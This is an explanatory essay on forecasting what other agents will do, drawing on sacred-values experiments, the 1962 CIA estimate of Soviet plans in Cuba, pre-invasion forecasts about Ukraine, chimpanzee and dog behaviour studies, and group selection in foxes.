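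The analyst can use this model without caring about the land. She needs to know who holds it sacred, which she can find out by asking, and that offers of money for sacred things generally insult people. As Weber recommended, she can take the value as given. She could also simulate the settler by imagining that someone offered her money for her child, and she would probably predict his reaction well. If she instead imagined being offered a billion dollars for a strip of hills, she would be tempted and would wrongly expect him to be.

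Analysts who forecast what rival governments will do often rely on the first of these models. The choice of terms also matters to anyone trying to infer a reward function, a mathematical statement of how much an agent values each outcome. A list of outcomes that leaves out how the agent came by them cannot represent the insult of being offered money for sacred land.

### From survey answers to behaviour

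Nobody in the experiment gave up any land or received any money. A person loses nothing by telling an interviewer that a deal is disgusting, and might do it to send a message to the other side. The main measure of support for violence was also indirect, since participants estimated how far their own people would support violent opposition.

Atran replies that real offers produce the same reaction. Shortly before Israel evacuated its settlers from Gaza, the team showed settlers the compensation the government was offering. The settlers fiercely rejected it and expressed more readiness to use violence against their own government. This is closer to a real decision, but expressing readiness for violence is still different from committing it. In other studies, some people refused real money to write anonymously that they did not believe in God, even though they could burn the paper afterwards.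 This shows that some people will give up money for a sacred value, but not that the offer makes them more hostile.

The question that identifies holders of sacred values can also miss people who react as those holders do. Sheikh and colleagues report that offers of money for the right of return backfired even among Palestinians who did not class it as sacred. An analyst relying on their answers would have expected the money to soften their opposition. Perhaps people take offence on behalf of a value that most of their community holds sacred, even if they would consider a compromise themselves.

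The same paper lists replications of the backfire effect in disputes over Iran's nuclear programme, Islamic law in Indonesia, and Kashmir and the Babri mosque in India. The Iranian evidence is thin, since one of the experiments was an online survey in English of 75 people, only eight of whom held the nuclear programme sacred.

In a more recent poll, by contrast, two material offers appealed to more Palestinian opponents of a peace agreement than a symbolic concession did. In July 2024, during the war in Gaza, pollsters presented 1,270 Palestinians and 900 Israelis with a detailed two-state agreement that divided Jerusalem and admitted 100,000 refugees to Israel. Only 34 per cent of Palestinians and 25 per cent of Israeli Jews supported it, according to *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024), a report by the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research and Tel Aviv University that Khalil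 Shikaki of the 2007 team helped to write. The pollsters then asked half of each sample about possible additions. Of the Palestinians who had opposed the agreement, 54 per cent were more willing to support it if Israel let an agreed number of Palestinians work there, and 40 per cent if refugees received money, homes and land in the country where they now live. For the symbolic concession, an Israeli acknowledgement of the Palestinians' historic and religious links to the land, the figure was 37 per cent.

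The poll did not separate people who held the issues sacred from those who did not, so gains among the second group could hide a backlash among the first. It also asked people directly whether each addition made the agreement more attractive, which may prompt them to say yes simply because the addition is a benefit. Ginges and colleagues avoided this by showing each version to different people. So the poll does not refute their result, but it is a good reason to doubt that material offers will backfire across a whole population.

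### How sacred values bend

In laboratory experiments, people often give up a supposedly sacred value when enough is at stake, for example when giving it up would save many lives. Some researchers, including Tetlock, have concluded that such values are only "pseudo-sacred", meaning that people say they would never compromise and then find a way to do so.

Atran objects that these experiments asked students about things they would never have to defend, whereas people in real wars have died for sacred values and sacrificed their families. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody means it when they call a value sacred. But Atran's interviews with political leaders show that people can be flexible about sacred values. Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, refused a peace deal without a right of return, and became angry when the interviewers added American aid for rebuilding,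 saying, "We do not sell ourselves for any amount." When they suggested an Israeli apology for 1948 instead, he said it was an important beginning but not enough. Other Hamas leaders indicated that they could keep the right of return in principle while accepting an apology, the return of a token number of refugees, and financial compensation as a "blood payment" to victims.

So people who are offended by money as a price may still accept it as redress. This also fits the model, because the offence comes from the exchange. Atran concedes that the leaders may have been posturing, and other commanders on their side objected. For a forecaster, knowing which kinds of offer move people matters more than knowing whether their values are truly infinite.

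Peer pressure may also move people who hold a value sacred, although the evidence conflicts. Sheikh and colleagues asked 1,200 Palestinians to rank eight values, after reminding some of them that other Palestinians strongly supported sovereignty over Palestine's borders and airspace. People who did not hold this sovereignty sacred ranked it higher if they had been reminded, but the reminder made no difference to those who did. By contrast, *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* describes an experiment in which about 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate learned that their peers were less willing than they were to fight and die for various values. They were outraged, but their own stated willingness fell, with no sign that it fell less for sacred values than for others.

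The toll of a long war can also weaken people's refusal to compromise. *At any cost* (Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion. The researchers randomly varied the features of possible strategies to measure how much each affected support. Participants rejected political and territorial concessions to Russia regardless of the toll of fighting on. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the same researchers questioned 2,580 Ukrainians from largely the same places. *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (2026) reports that respondents still categorically rejected Russian control, but that their resistance to neutrality or to giving up territory had weakened. Dill and colleagues offered nobody a payment, so their work doesn't test the backfire effect, but it suggests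 that forecasters should ask again from time to time which values people refuse to trade.

### Devoted actors

American officials overestimated the Iraqi army's will to fight in 2014 and underestimated Ukraine's in 2022. Atran thinks forecasters could avoid such mistakes by looking for what he calls devoted actors, people who hold a value sacred and whose identity is "fused" with a group. In one test of fusion, people drag a small circle labelled "Me" towards a large one representing their group, and count as fused if they place it at the very centre.

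In January 2025, after 15 months of war, Atran's team surveyed 500 people in Gaza. About a fifth both held rule by Islamic law sacred and were fused with Palestine, and only this group scored above the midpoint on a scale of willingness to make sacrifices such as fighting and dying. The team had found a similar pattern in two Moroccan neighbourhoods with a history of recruitment to jihadist groups. In Spain, even people who were fused with their country and held democracy sacred scored below the midpoint. In Taiwan, 49 per cent of 613 reservists, first responders and others likely to face an invasion counted as devoted actors, but whether they would act as predicted can be checked only if Taiwan is invaded. The best evidence about behaviour is from Iraq, where the fighters who expressed most willingness to sacrifice belonged to groups that had also suffered heavy casualties and spent long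 periods at the front.

Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021), in *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, cast doubt on the combined effect of fusion and sacred values that Atran describes. In six studies of Americans and Spaniards with views on gun rights or abortion, fusion with the cause was the best predictor of stated willingness to fight and die for it. Sacred values added little after accounting for fusion, and having both did not produce extra willingness. Few of these people can have expected to die over gun control, so the result may not carry over to a war. Still, asking what people hold sacred may not tell a forecaster much about who will fight. The researchers did not offer anyone money to give up the cause, the situation in which asking about sacred values has predicted behaviour best.

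## The American estimate of Soviet plans in Cuba, 1962

In late July 1962 Soviet ships began bringing weapons and technicians to Cuba on an unprecedented scale, and American intelligence analysts had to work out what the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, intended there. Ginges's team could learn which values settlers held sacred by asking them, but Soviet officials had strong reasons to mislead the Americans about Cuba, and did so. The analysts therefore had to rely on Khrushchev's past conduct, what the ships seemed to be carrying, and their own ideas about what a man in his position would want.

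On 19 September the American intelligence agencies approved Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, a joint forecast for the country's leaders. They judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to place nuclear missiles in Cuba that could strike the United States, though John McCone, the director of the CIA, had been warning since 10 August that it might. The first of these missiles had probably arrived already. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, which set off the Cuban missile crisis, and two weeks later Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

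### What a cautious Soviet leader would do

The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) concluded that the Soviet Union valued Cuba mainly for its political advantages, and was sending arms to protect Fidel Castro's communist government from an American attempt to overthrow it. Soviet fear of such an attempt was reasonable, since American-backed exiles had landed at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 to overthrow Castro. But the estimators thought Soviet leaders could see that building an offensive base there might provoke the invasion the arms were meant to prevent.

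The estimators also considered why the Soviet Union might send missiles to Cuba. Missiles there would add to its limited number of intercontinental ones, and Soviet leaders might think that defying the United States "would be worth a good deal if they could get away with it". But the estimators thought those leaders would "almost certainly" conclude that they could not do so without provoking a dangerous American reaction. Lehman (1962) quotes these passages in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review for McCone.

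Finally, the estimators argued from precedent. The Soviet Union had never stationed such missiles outside its own territory, even in its satellite states, and had never shown itself willing to take such a risk with the United States. The estimators thought a submarine base more likely. They wrote that the government should examine the possibility of missiles carefully, but they considered it remote, and no agency dissented.

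The forecast depended on the assumptions that Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Castro, disliked risk, and expected the Americans to react strongly. The estimators then worked out what a sensible person with those wishes and beliefs would do, an approach much like Dennett's intentional stance.

Lehman calls the estimators' judgement of how much risk the Soviet Union would accept "gravely in error", and points out that the Soviet record was less reassuring than they thought. In August, during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over West New Guinea, Soviet crews took six submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command, risking a clash with an American ally over something that was not vital to Soviet interests. The risk was far smaller than in Cuba, but a forecaster who relied on precedent should have considered the most recent one. Lehman also thinks the estimators gave too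 little weight to the speed of the Cuban buildup and to the probability that Soviet troops were manning the new installations.

### What the air-defence missiles were for

On 29 August a U-2 photographed sites for the SA-2, a surface-to-air missile that could shoot down high-flying aircraft. By 8 September, after a second flight, analysts had counted twelve sites and expected an eventual total of about 25, enough to cover the island.

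McCone was on his honeymoon in France, according to the National Security Archive, but he followed events by cable. The CIA's document collection *Prelude to Crisis* reprints his replies. On 10 September he wrote that he found such "extensive costly defenses" difficult to explain. He suggested that the Soviets wanted to stop American spy flights so that they could install medium-range ballistic missiles in secret.

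The estimators had tried to predict what Khrushchev would do from the goals they presumed he had. McCone instead looked for a goal that would explain what the Soviets were already doing, which is an informal version of inverse planning.

The Board of National Estimates, the CIA group responsible for the estimate, replied the next day that there were better explanations for the air defences. It also pointed out that Cuba was "leaking like sieve from ground observation alone", so shooting down aircraft would not keep a secret. McCone had already written that such a costly effort at secrecy did not fit with letting refugees leave and travellers come and go, but he still thought secrecy was the most likely purpose.

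This kind of reasoning works only if the rival goals explain the behaviour less well. The Soviet Union was already supplying surface-to-air missiles to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq, and had not sent ballistic missiles after them. Indonesia's contracts included 14 SA-2 sites. The presence of SA-2s in Cuba was therefore weak evidence by itself for McCone's view. His better argument was that Cuba's defences seemed stronger than those the Soviets had given most of their satellites.

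### How far McCone was lucky

McCone first raised the possibility of ballistic missiles at a meeting 19 days before the U-2 photographed the air defences, so he cannot have got the idea from the photographs. At the same meeting he suggested that the Soviets might be bringing in electronic equipment to use against the American space centre at Cape Canaveral, and on 7 September he had a "hunch" about short-range missiles. Because he named several threats, he was more likely to be right about one of them.

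He also had strong views about Cuba. On 21 August he proposed a plan that included sending enough troops to occupy the country and destroy Castro's government. Two days later he told Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, that Cuba was America's most serious problem and that Cuba's success would lead to the fall of Latin America. Because he already believed this, he needed less evidence than the estimators did to expect Soviet missiles there.

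His account of the Soviet plan was also partly wrong. He expected the ballistic missiles to arrive after the air defences were complete, but the first ones probably arrived between 7 and 15 September, while the defences were still under construction. The U-2 that found the sites on 14 October met no resistance.

Yet the air defences did help hide the missiles. One U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory on 30 August, and the Americans lost another over China on 8 September. Senior officials did not want a third incident, so they approved only short flights over Cuba that avoided the known SA-2 sites. As a result, nobody photographed the western end of the island for more than a month. Lehman notes that the first groups of SA-2 sites surrounded the areas where the Soviets planned to put ballistic missiles.

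We cannot tell from one success whether McCone had a better method or was more inclined to expect the worst. We would need to know how often he raised similar alarms that proved false. False alarms about Cuba were common. The CIA's files held 211 reports of missile activity there from before 1962, and every one was either false or a misreading of something else.

McCone's suspicion was useful mainly because it gave him a reason to keep looking. On 4 October he objected strongly to the limits on flights, and five days later officials approved a flight over western Cuba. By then CIA analysts had matched two reports of convoys carrying long objects and picked out San Cristóbal as a suspected missile site.

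### Kent's defence

Sherman Kent, who headed the Board of National Estimates, argues in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that the estimate was wrong but reasonable. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports that could have pointed to offensive missiles. Kent thought at most two or three of these should have "stopped the clock", and none had reached Washington by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong.

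Kent was also impatient with critics who said that the estimators should have put themselves in the Soviet leaders' place. He replied that this was the first rule of the job, and that telling an analyst about it was like recommending wheat flour to a pastry cook. The agencies employed experts on the Soviet Union to do this, and the experts had tried to reason as its leaders did.

Kent thinks forecasters can usually predict what a foreign leader will do because he is sane, has to consult advisers, knows his country's interests and is well informed. He says this approach had worked in hundreds of cases, though he does not say how often it failed. It fails when a leader does something that looks suicidal to outsiders. "We missed the Soviet decision", he writes, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake."

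The estimators had correctly judged the American mood, which Khrushchev had misjudged. When he backed down, Kent felt that events had in a way vindicated them. This is a fair defence of their reasoning about the likely outcome, but their job was to forecast whether Khrushchev would try to put missiles in Cuba, and that depended on what he expected to happen.

Kent ended by asking how information reached Khrushchev. Perhaps the Soviet ambassador in Washington had reported the American mood accurately, but leaders in Moscow had ignored him because they trusted stolen documents more. If so, the estimators were wrong to assume that a fact obvious to any newspaper reader in Washington would reach Khrushchev.

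### How the gamble could have looked sensible

In *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba*, another part of the CIA used information available up to December 1963 to try to reconstruct Khrushchev's thinking, including why he believed his conduct was rational. It warned that almost every question about Soviet motives has more than one possible answer.

According to this study, the Soviets wanted missiles in Cuba mainly to change the balance of power. Forty launchers there would have increased Soviet strategic missile capability against the United States by more than 60 per cent, much sooner than building intercontinental missiles at home could have. Khrushchev could also have used them as a bargaining chip, particularly over Berlin. McCone had suggested something similar on 20 September, when he wrote that the Soviets might take an unexpected risk to gain a "trading position".

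According to the study, Khrushchev expected the Americans to tolerate the missiles because they had not sent troops to rescue the exiles at the Bay of Pigs and had accepted the Berlin Wall. If they did object, he probably expected a blockade at worst, followed by long negotiations. If those went badly, he could withdraw the missiles and probably still save Castro. On this account, American conduct suggested only a marginal chance of success, but wishful thinking led Khrushchev to consider success probable.

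Some made-up numbers show how differently the same gamble can look. Suppose a leader weighs what he gains if the Americans accept the missiles against what he loses if they act, multiplying each by how likely he thinks it is:

| Soviet leader | Chance that the Americans act | Gain if they don't | Loss if they do | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the estimators imagined him | 80% | 50 | 100 | −70 |
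| Expects the Americans to give way | 20% | 50 | 100 | +20 |
| Values the missiles far more | 80% | 500 | 100 | +20 |
| Thinks he can back out cheaply | 80% | 50 | 10 | +2 |

The last three leaders all send the missiles, and none of them is irrational. They differ from the estimators' leader in what they believe or value, but all four decide in the same way. If the CIA study is right, Khrushchev differed from the estimators' leader in all three ways to some degree.

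The historian John Lewis Gaddis argues that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive, and that the fear of losing Cuba to an invasion mattered more to him than the strategic gain. On that account, the estimators understood his main goal but misjudged how he would pursue it. Kent concedes that they never argued that the Soviets might see long-range missiles as a stronger way to protect Castro.

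### Whether this was mirror imaging

In *The Perils of Analysis*, an article in a CIA journal, Smith (2007) accuses Kent's team of mirror imaging, or assuming that a foreign leader reasoned as they did and shared their values. In Smith's view, they pictured a Soviet leader as "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion. They assumed that leaders in Moscow knew how angry Americans were about Castro, and Smith finds no sign in Kent's article that anyone checked this.

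Smith is right about that assumption. The estimators wrote that any decision to send more offensive weapons, such as light bombers, would depend heavily on how the Soviets expected the Americans to react. But when they considered ballistic missiles, they answered this crucial question with their own view of the American mood, and qualified the answer with "almost certainly". Three-year-olds make a similar mistake when they predict that Maxi will look for his chocolate where they themselves know it is.

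Mirror imaging describes the estimate as a whole less well. The estimators predicted caution from the Soviet record, not by asking what Americans would do. Projecting American conduct onto the Soviet Union would have given them good reason to expect missiles, because the United States had put its own in Italy and Turkey. McCone did reason by mirror image, and he was right. He made the comparison with Italy and Turkey on 10 August, and on 16 September he used American missiles he had seen in Britain and Italy to work out how quickly the Soviets could set up theirs.

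Hindsight also makes it too easy to diagnose mirror imaging. If Khrushchev had decided against the missiles, few people would have accused the estimators of it, although their reasoning would have been the same. A fair criticism has to identify something they could have corrected at the time. They could have asked how sure they were that Khrushchev understood the American mood, and lowered their confidence in the estimate accordingly.

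Smith suggests that checking the assumption might have led the American government to state its feelings clearly to the Soviets, but admits that the effect on the forecast is debatable. President Kennedy did issue a public warning on 4 September. According to the CIA study, the warning shook Khrushchev's confidence but did not stop him, and even a strong, specific warning earlier might not have deterred him, because he believed he could always withdraw.

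### The weeks before the invasion of Ukraine

Western governments faced a similar problem in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. *The Effect of Psychological Biases* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, draws on interviews with officials from NATO and several of its member states.

Senior American officials had concluded by early January that Russia would invade Ukraine, though some still wondered in February whether it would take only part of the country. Officials in Poland and the Baltic states also took the threat seriously. Most French, German and Dutch officials doubted it, and some senior British advisers thought almost until the invasion that Vladimir Putin was probably bluffing.

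The doubters had evidence of Russian preparations. Intelligence officers described the forces on Ukraine's border, and a German official recalled that the army's blood supplies should have been a clear sign. At NATO headquarters, some people responded to such briefings by asking, "but why would Putin do this?" They discounted what his army was doing because of their assumptions about his values, whereas Kent's team had no direct evidence of missiles to discount.

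They also had some better reasons for doubt. Russia had held large exercises in the area for years, and the preparations for those had looked much the same. Many French and German officials distrusted American intelligence because of the invasion of Iraq in 2003. A French officer said his colleagues thought the Americans were lying about how precise their information was.

A senior French diplomat told the researchers that the mistake was to think "our rationality was exactly the same as Putin's". The diplomat still thought the invasion had made no sense for Russia, much as Kent thought events had proved him right about the risks in Cuba. Sweijs and colleagues say that Western analysts underestimated how much Russia's leaders valued control of Ukraine, and did not realise how little resistance those leaders expected from Ukraine and the West. American officials had warned Putin that an invasion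 would cost Russia a tenth of its economic output. If he regarded Ukraine as anything like a sacred value, this threat would have deterred him less than they expected.

These interviews took place after the invasion, so officials may have fitted their memories to the outcome. Sweijs and colleagues also list seven psychological biases, including a failure to imagine war and a refusal to accept unwelcome evidence, but they did not try to measure the effect of each. The same disbelief could be an example of several of these biases.

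They suggest that Poland and the Baltic states read the signs better because they understood Russian thinking more deeply. That may be true, but countries that Russia has attacked before may also expect an attack more often, including when none is coming. As with McCone, we can judge a correct warning better if we know how many other warnings were false. The American forecast is more impressive because American officials became more confident as evidence accumulated.

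### Red teams and other remedies

One common remedy for mirror imaging is a red team, a group that acts as the enemy and works out how the enemy would respond to events. Kent describes an intelligence service that recruited former communists for a red team to imitate the Soviet leadership. They soon produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" to Soviet problems, but Kent says neither Stalin nor Khrushchev "would have given the time of day" to them. The group had learned to think like communists in general, which did not tell them what a particular communist would do.

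Kent had an estimate to defend, and this is only one story, so it does not show that red teams fail. The experiments by Eyal and colleagues, in which perspective taking failed, give some reason to share his doubts. But the participants had no training in the other person's history or politics, so the result may not apply to professional analysts. A fair test would compare the records of red teams and ordinary analysts after both had forecast the same events many times.

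A red team could still be useful if it raised a possibility that others had overlooked. Kent's estimators had already considered the possibility of missiles but assigned it too low a probability, so a red team would have helped only by giving the estimators a reason to raise it.

Smith recommends that analysts write down their key assumptions and compare rival explanations systematically, but gives no figures to show that this improves forecasts. Since the 1990s, American policymakers have increasingly asked about unlikely outcomes with serious consequences. Kent had argued against describing the worst case every time, because readers would either stop listening or be frightened into a bad decision. Giving a probability avoids part of this problem, since an analyst can report a one-in-five chance of missiles without predicting them.

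Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. The Board did this on 11 September, when it told McCone that a sudden crackdown on refugees and legal travel would strongly suggest that the Soviets wanted to build up their forces secretly. On 27 September the CIA reported to the president that Cuba had barred Western correspondents from leaving Havana without special permission. This restricted journalists rather than refugees, so it did not quite match the Board's description, but it was close enough to justify reviewing the estimate. The Board left the estimate unchanged until the U-2 photographed the missile sites.

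## Human terms applied to chimpanzees, dogs and natural selection

Unlike the American estimators trying to predict Khrushchev, people who work with animals are not predicting another human, yet they routinely call animals shy, jealous or guilty. Scientists call this anthropomorphism, and many treat it as a mistake by definition. It can also be a way of making predictions, and then it should be judged by how often they come true. Human terms helped the staff of one laboratory predict how chimpanzees would behave. The same kind of terms have misled dog owners trying to work out whether a dog has stolen food, and biologists who expected natural selection to produce the kind of outcome a person would have chosen.

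### Two years of records without mental words

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that a scientist should describe what an animal does and leave out what it might feel. The staff of the Yerkes Laboratories tried this for two years with their adult chimpanzees. The psychologist Donald Hebb (1946) writes in *Emotion in Man and Animal* that they recorded the animals' behaviour in a formal experiment, hoping to describe objectively how individuals differed. They got an "almost endless series of specific acts" in which nobody could find any order.

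The staff also described the animals in ordinary human words. They called one chimpanzee friendly but quick-tempered, and said that another hated people. According to Hebb, a newcomer who had heard such descriptions could handle the animals more safely than would otherwise have been possible. The staff based the descriptions on long acquaintance, having observed all but two of the colony's 30 adolescent and adult chimpanzees daily for between 6 and 19 years.

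Hebb gives no injury counts for newcomers with and without this advice, so the claim relies on reports from people who used the vocabulary themselves. They would probably have noticed if it had been useless, though, because a wrong prediction could leave an attendant with a badly bitten arm.

### What the word "shy" summarises

Hebb defines an emotion as a state, inferred from behaviour, that makes an animal more likely to act in certain ways. He makes no claim about what the animal experiences. Hebb thinks staff who named a chimpanzee's emotion were comparing its behaviour at the time with its usual behaviour, often without realising how much of its past they were taking into account.

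He illustrates this with three words for avoidance. The staff spoke of fear when a chimpanzee avoided a particular object or place, perhaps violently. They called a chimpanzee nervous when, for a while, it startled more easily than usual for no apparent reason. They called it shy when it avoided strangers but was less wary of people it knew. Someone who sees a chimpanzee back away from a visitor can't choose between these words without knowing how it behaves with its keepers.

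This also explains why the words were more useful than the records. A record that a chimpanzee backed away from a visitor at ten o'clock describes one event, whereas calling it shy implies that it will back away from the next stranger too, and will probably come closer once it knows him. People already know how shyness, anger and friendliness work in other people, so a single word gives them a set of expectations. This is the theory-based prediction described earlier, with a theory of human behaviour applied to chimpanzees. The staff may also have imagined themselves in the animals' place, as in Yudkowsky's empathic inference, but Hebb's explanation doesn't require this.

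Applying human terms to chimpanzees worked for long patterns of behaviour but not for single signs. A chimpanzee may scream only to welcome approaching food. Sputtering with the lips sounds derisive but usually goes with friendliness, while hair standing on end is a warning to anyone within reach. Hebb notes that people are even worse at reading chimpanzees' facial expressions than one another's.

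Some signs of emotion were unique to one animal. In an experiment on avoidance, Hebb offered food to a chimpanzee called Soda before and after opening a box that contained something alarming. At first she plainly recoiled from the objects that frightened other chimpanzees. Later she would take the food, walk without apparent haste to a spot about ten feet away and watch the infants next door. Hebb concluded that she was afraid, though someone who saw this only once might have thought she was bored. She did it only in this situation, and when the lid of the box dropped by accident on two occasions, she jumped back more sharply than she usually did at such noises.

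Objective records could still work, since someone with modern statistical methods might well find patterns in the Yerkes records that the staff missed. Hebb himself saw the human words as a starting point. He wanted to work out which facts about behaviour each word was based on, so that scientists could state those facts explicitly.

### Bimba, Pati and Frank

The staff considered the chimpanzee Bimba friendly but quick-tempered, while another, Pati, was said to hate people. Both attacked their keepers, and nobody could reliably tell one's attacks from the other's. Bimba was said to attack from anger and Pati from hate because they behaved differently the rest of the time. Bimba sought out people and encouraged them to pet her, while Pati had a long history of vicious attacks and made few friendly approaches.

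The staff thought the difference between Bimba and Pati showed in how the two attacked. They remembered Bimba attacking openly, after someone had made a movement that looked like a threat or a tease, and Pati attacking by stealth. When they began to record how each attack happened, they found that this remembered difference was false. Bimba made more attacks without cause than Pati, and fairly often she first drew the observer within reach by seeming friendly. Hebb warns against reading much into Bimba's higher number, because people came close to her more often and so gave her more chances.

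An attendant who trusted the staff's memories would have wrongly felt safe beside Bimba as long as he did not provoke her. "Quick-tempered" correctly implied that she would usually be friendly, but it also implied that her attacks would have causes, and nobody could find a cause for many of them. One caretaker explained her attacks by saying that she resented "a fancied lack of attention". Hebb defends such remarks as reasonable summaries if we interpret them as we would interpret remarks about a person. But this explanation is useless for prediction, because it can be applied to any attack afterwards and gives no warning of the next one.

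Two years of recording everything had produced nothing usable. Everyone shared an error that was corrected only when one kind of event was recorded to settle one question, and the staff needed the human words to know which question to ask.

Another weakness showed in the case of Frank, a chimpanzee the staff generally thought exceptionally friendly and trustworthy. One day he spent two or three minutes getting a good grip on an attendant's forearm through the wire of his cage, in an apparently friendly way, and then began to bite and gnaw at it. He had never made such an attack. His reputation had made the attack easier, since people take fewer precautions with an animal they trust.

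Afterwards the staff discussed the attack repeatedly but wouldn't name an emotion behind it. They also declined to explain the occasional aggression of Kambi, whom they regarded as a "screw-ball". A male called Shorty might scratch or bite someone who approached, then turn peaceful almost at once if he could examine the person's skin or clothing. After two years, the staff only tentatively considered him friendly.

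Hebb uses these refusals to show that the staff did not apply human terms indiscriminately. The refusals do support his point, but they also limit what his evidence shows. If people withdraw a word whenever an animal's behaviour stops fitting it, the word will seem to predict behaviour better than it does. The staff called Frank "friendly" until he bit someone, and a fair assessment would count that bite as a failed prediction.

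### The guilty look in dogs

Many dog owners have come home to a mess and found the dog unusually still, looking away and thumping its tail slowly. Some take this "guilty look" to mean the dog knows it has broken a rule.

In 2009 Alexandra Horowitz, who studies dog behaviour at Barnard College, tested this with 14 dogs. Each owner forbade the dog to eat a treat and left the room. Then either the dog ate the treat or the experimenter removed it. When the owners returned, some scolded their dogs and others greeted them warmly. Horowitz led some owners to believe, wrongly, that their dogs had eaten the treat, so she could compare guilty and innocent dogs that got the same reception.

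The dogs looked guilty more often when they were scolded, but no more often when they had eaten the treat than when they had not. Dogs that had obeyed but were scolded anyway gave the most exaggerated looks. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced by the dogs' action*, suggest that these dogs were more frightened because they did not expect the scolding.

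Owners often object that their dogs look guilty before anyone scolds them. Julie Hecht and two colleagues in Budapest tested this in 2012 by letting dogs break a rule about food on a table while their owners were out. Over the whole experiment, owners guessed better than chance whether their dogs had eaten the food. But they had seen their dogs' behaviour in an earlier trial, and Ostojić and colleagues think they probably relied on that. When the researchers looked only at owners who were likely to be judging by the dog's greeting, those owners did no better than chance. The owners' best evidence was apparently the dog's past behaviour, which is also what Hebb thought the Yerkes staff relied on.

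Ostojić and colleagues then ran a larger experiment in Croatia with 96 dogs. Each owner put down a piece of food, usually ham, forbade the dog to take it and left. The experimenter either let the dog eat the food or took it away. In half of the cases, the experimenter also put out a fresh piece before the owner came back, in case the sight of an empty spot was enough to worry the dog. The owners watched their dogs for ten seconds without speaking to or touching them, then said whether they thought the dog had eaten the food. The table shows how many thought it had.

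| | Food missing when the owner returned | Food back in place |
|---|---|---|
| Dog had eaten the food | 11 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Experimenter had removed the food | 15 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Overall, 26 of the 48 owners whose dogs had eaten the food thought their dogs had done so, and so did 26 of the 48 whose dogs had not. Assessed like the risk tools that parole boards use, the owners had a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 54 per cent each, so their verdicts carried no information about whether a dog had eaten the food. However, a sample of this size could miss a difference between the two rates of up to about 20 percentage points. The experimenter's presence may also have distracted the dogs from the owner's command, or made them think they had permission to eat. Ostojić and colleagues recommend repeating the test with an automatic device in place of the experimenter.

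Owners may still be right that they see the guilty look before they scold. In *Don't Be Fooled When a Dog Looks Guilty* (Scientific American), Hecht describes a dog called Nicki that used to shred paper when left alone. In the late 1970s a veterinarian in Wisconsin asked the owner to shred some paper herself, leave the house and come back. Nicki still looked guilty, apparently because she had learned that paper on the floor together with an owner at the door meant trouble. This is only one dog, but it suggests why missing food had no effect in Croatia, where the dogs had probably never been in trouble over a piece of ham that a stranger had handled.

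None of this settles whether dogs feel guilt, but a forecaster doesn't need to know. On Hebb's approach, "guilty" is a good word for a dog if the look goes with the other things guilty people do. The look should follow the offence whether or not anyone is angry, and a dog that shows it should be less likely to repeat the offence. The experiments count against the first expectation. Research from the late 1960s, cited by Hecht, counts against the second, because dogs reprimanded 15 seconds after a forbidden act went on committing it while also showing fear and appeasement. "Appeasement" fits the look better, because dogs and wolves use the same gestures to defuse many kinds of conflict.

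In one of Hecht's surveys, nearly 60 per cent of owners said that a dog's "guilty" look led them to scold it less. But calling the look guilty causes practical problems. An owner who thinks the dog is sorry will expect it to behave better next time, and may never ask whether it shredded the paper out of boredom or anxiety.

### Foxes that were supposed to hold back

In 1962 the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals regulate their own numbers for the good of the group. A population of foxes that breeds without limit will eat all the rabbits and starve. Foxes that breed less will leave enough rabbits for next year, and their population can spread into areas where faster-breeding populations have died out. This is group selection, in which whole groups survive or disappear according to their traits.

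In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky explains the flaw in the idea. Any nearby fox can eat the rabbits that a restrained fox leaves, and the unrestrained foxes raise more cubs. Restraint can spread only if its benefits go mostly to other restrained foxes.

Suppose foxes live in two valleys, and a restrained fox raises 10 per cent fewer surviving cubs than an unrestrained one in the same valley. Rabbits are more plentiful in the eastern valley, where most foxes are restrained, so foxes of either kind raise twice as many cubs there as in the western valley.

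| Valley | Restrained foxes | Unrestrained foxes | Restrained cubs | Unrestrained cubs | Restrained share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 80 | 20 | 144 | 40 | 80%, then 78% |
| West | 20 | 80 | 18 | 80 | 20%, then 18% |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 162 | 120 | 50%, then 57% |

The share of restrained foxes falls within each valley but rises overall, because the valley where they are common produces many more cubs. This happens only while the valleys differ greatly in their share of restrained foxes. If restrained foxes had made up 55 per cent of one valley and 45 per cent of the other, and the difference in cub numbers had shrunk in proportion, their overall share would have fallen from 50 to 48 per cent. Foxes that move between valleys make the two populations more alike and so remove the advantage.

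Yudkowsky gives the general condition as *C*/*B* < *F*. *C* is what an animal loses by restraint, *B* is what the others gain, and *F* is how much the groups differ, from 0 when all have the same mixture of types to 1 when each contains only one type. *F* is 0.36 in the first version of the example and 0.01 in the second. Yudkowsky cites a simulation in which restraint-like behaviour reduced an animal's reproductive success by 3 per cent and doubled the success of groups where everyone practised it. Selfish and unselfish types coexisted in groups of 25 animals, but the selfish type took over when the groups had 50 animals or the reduction was 6 per cent.

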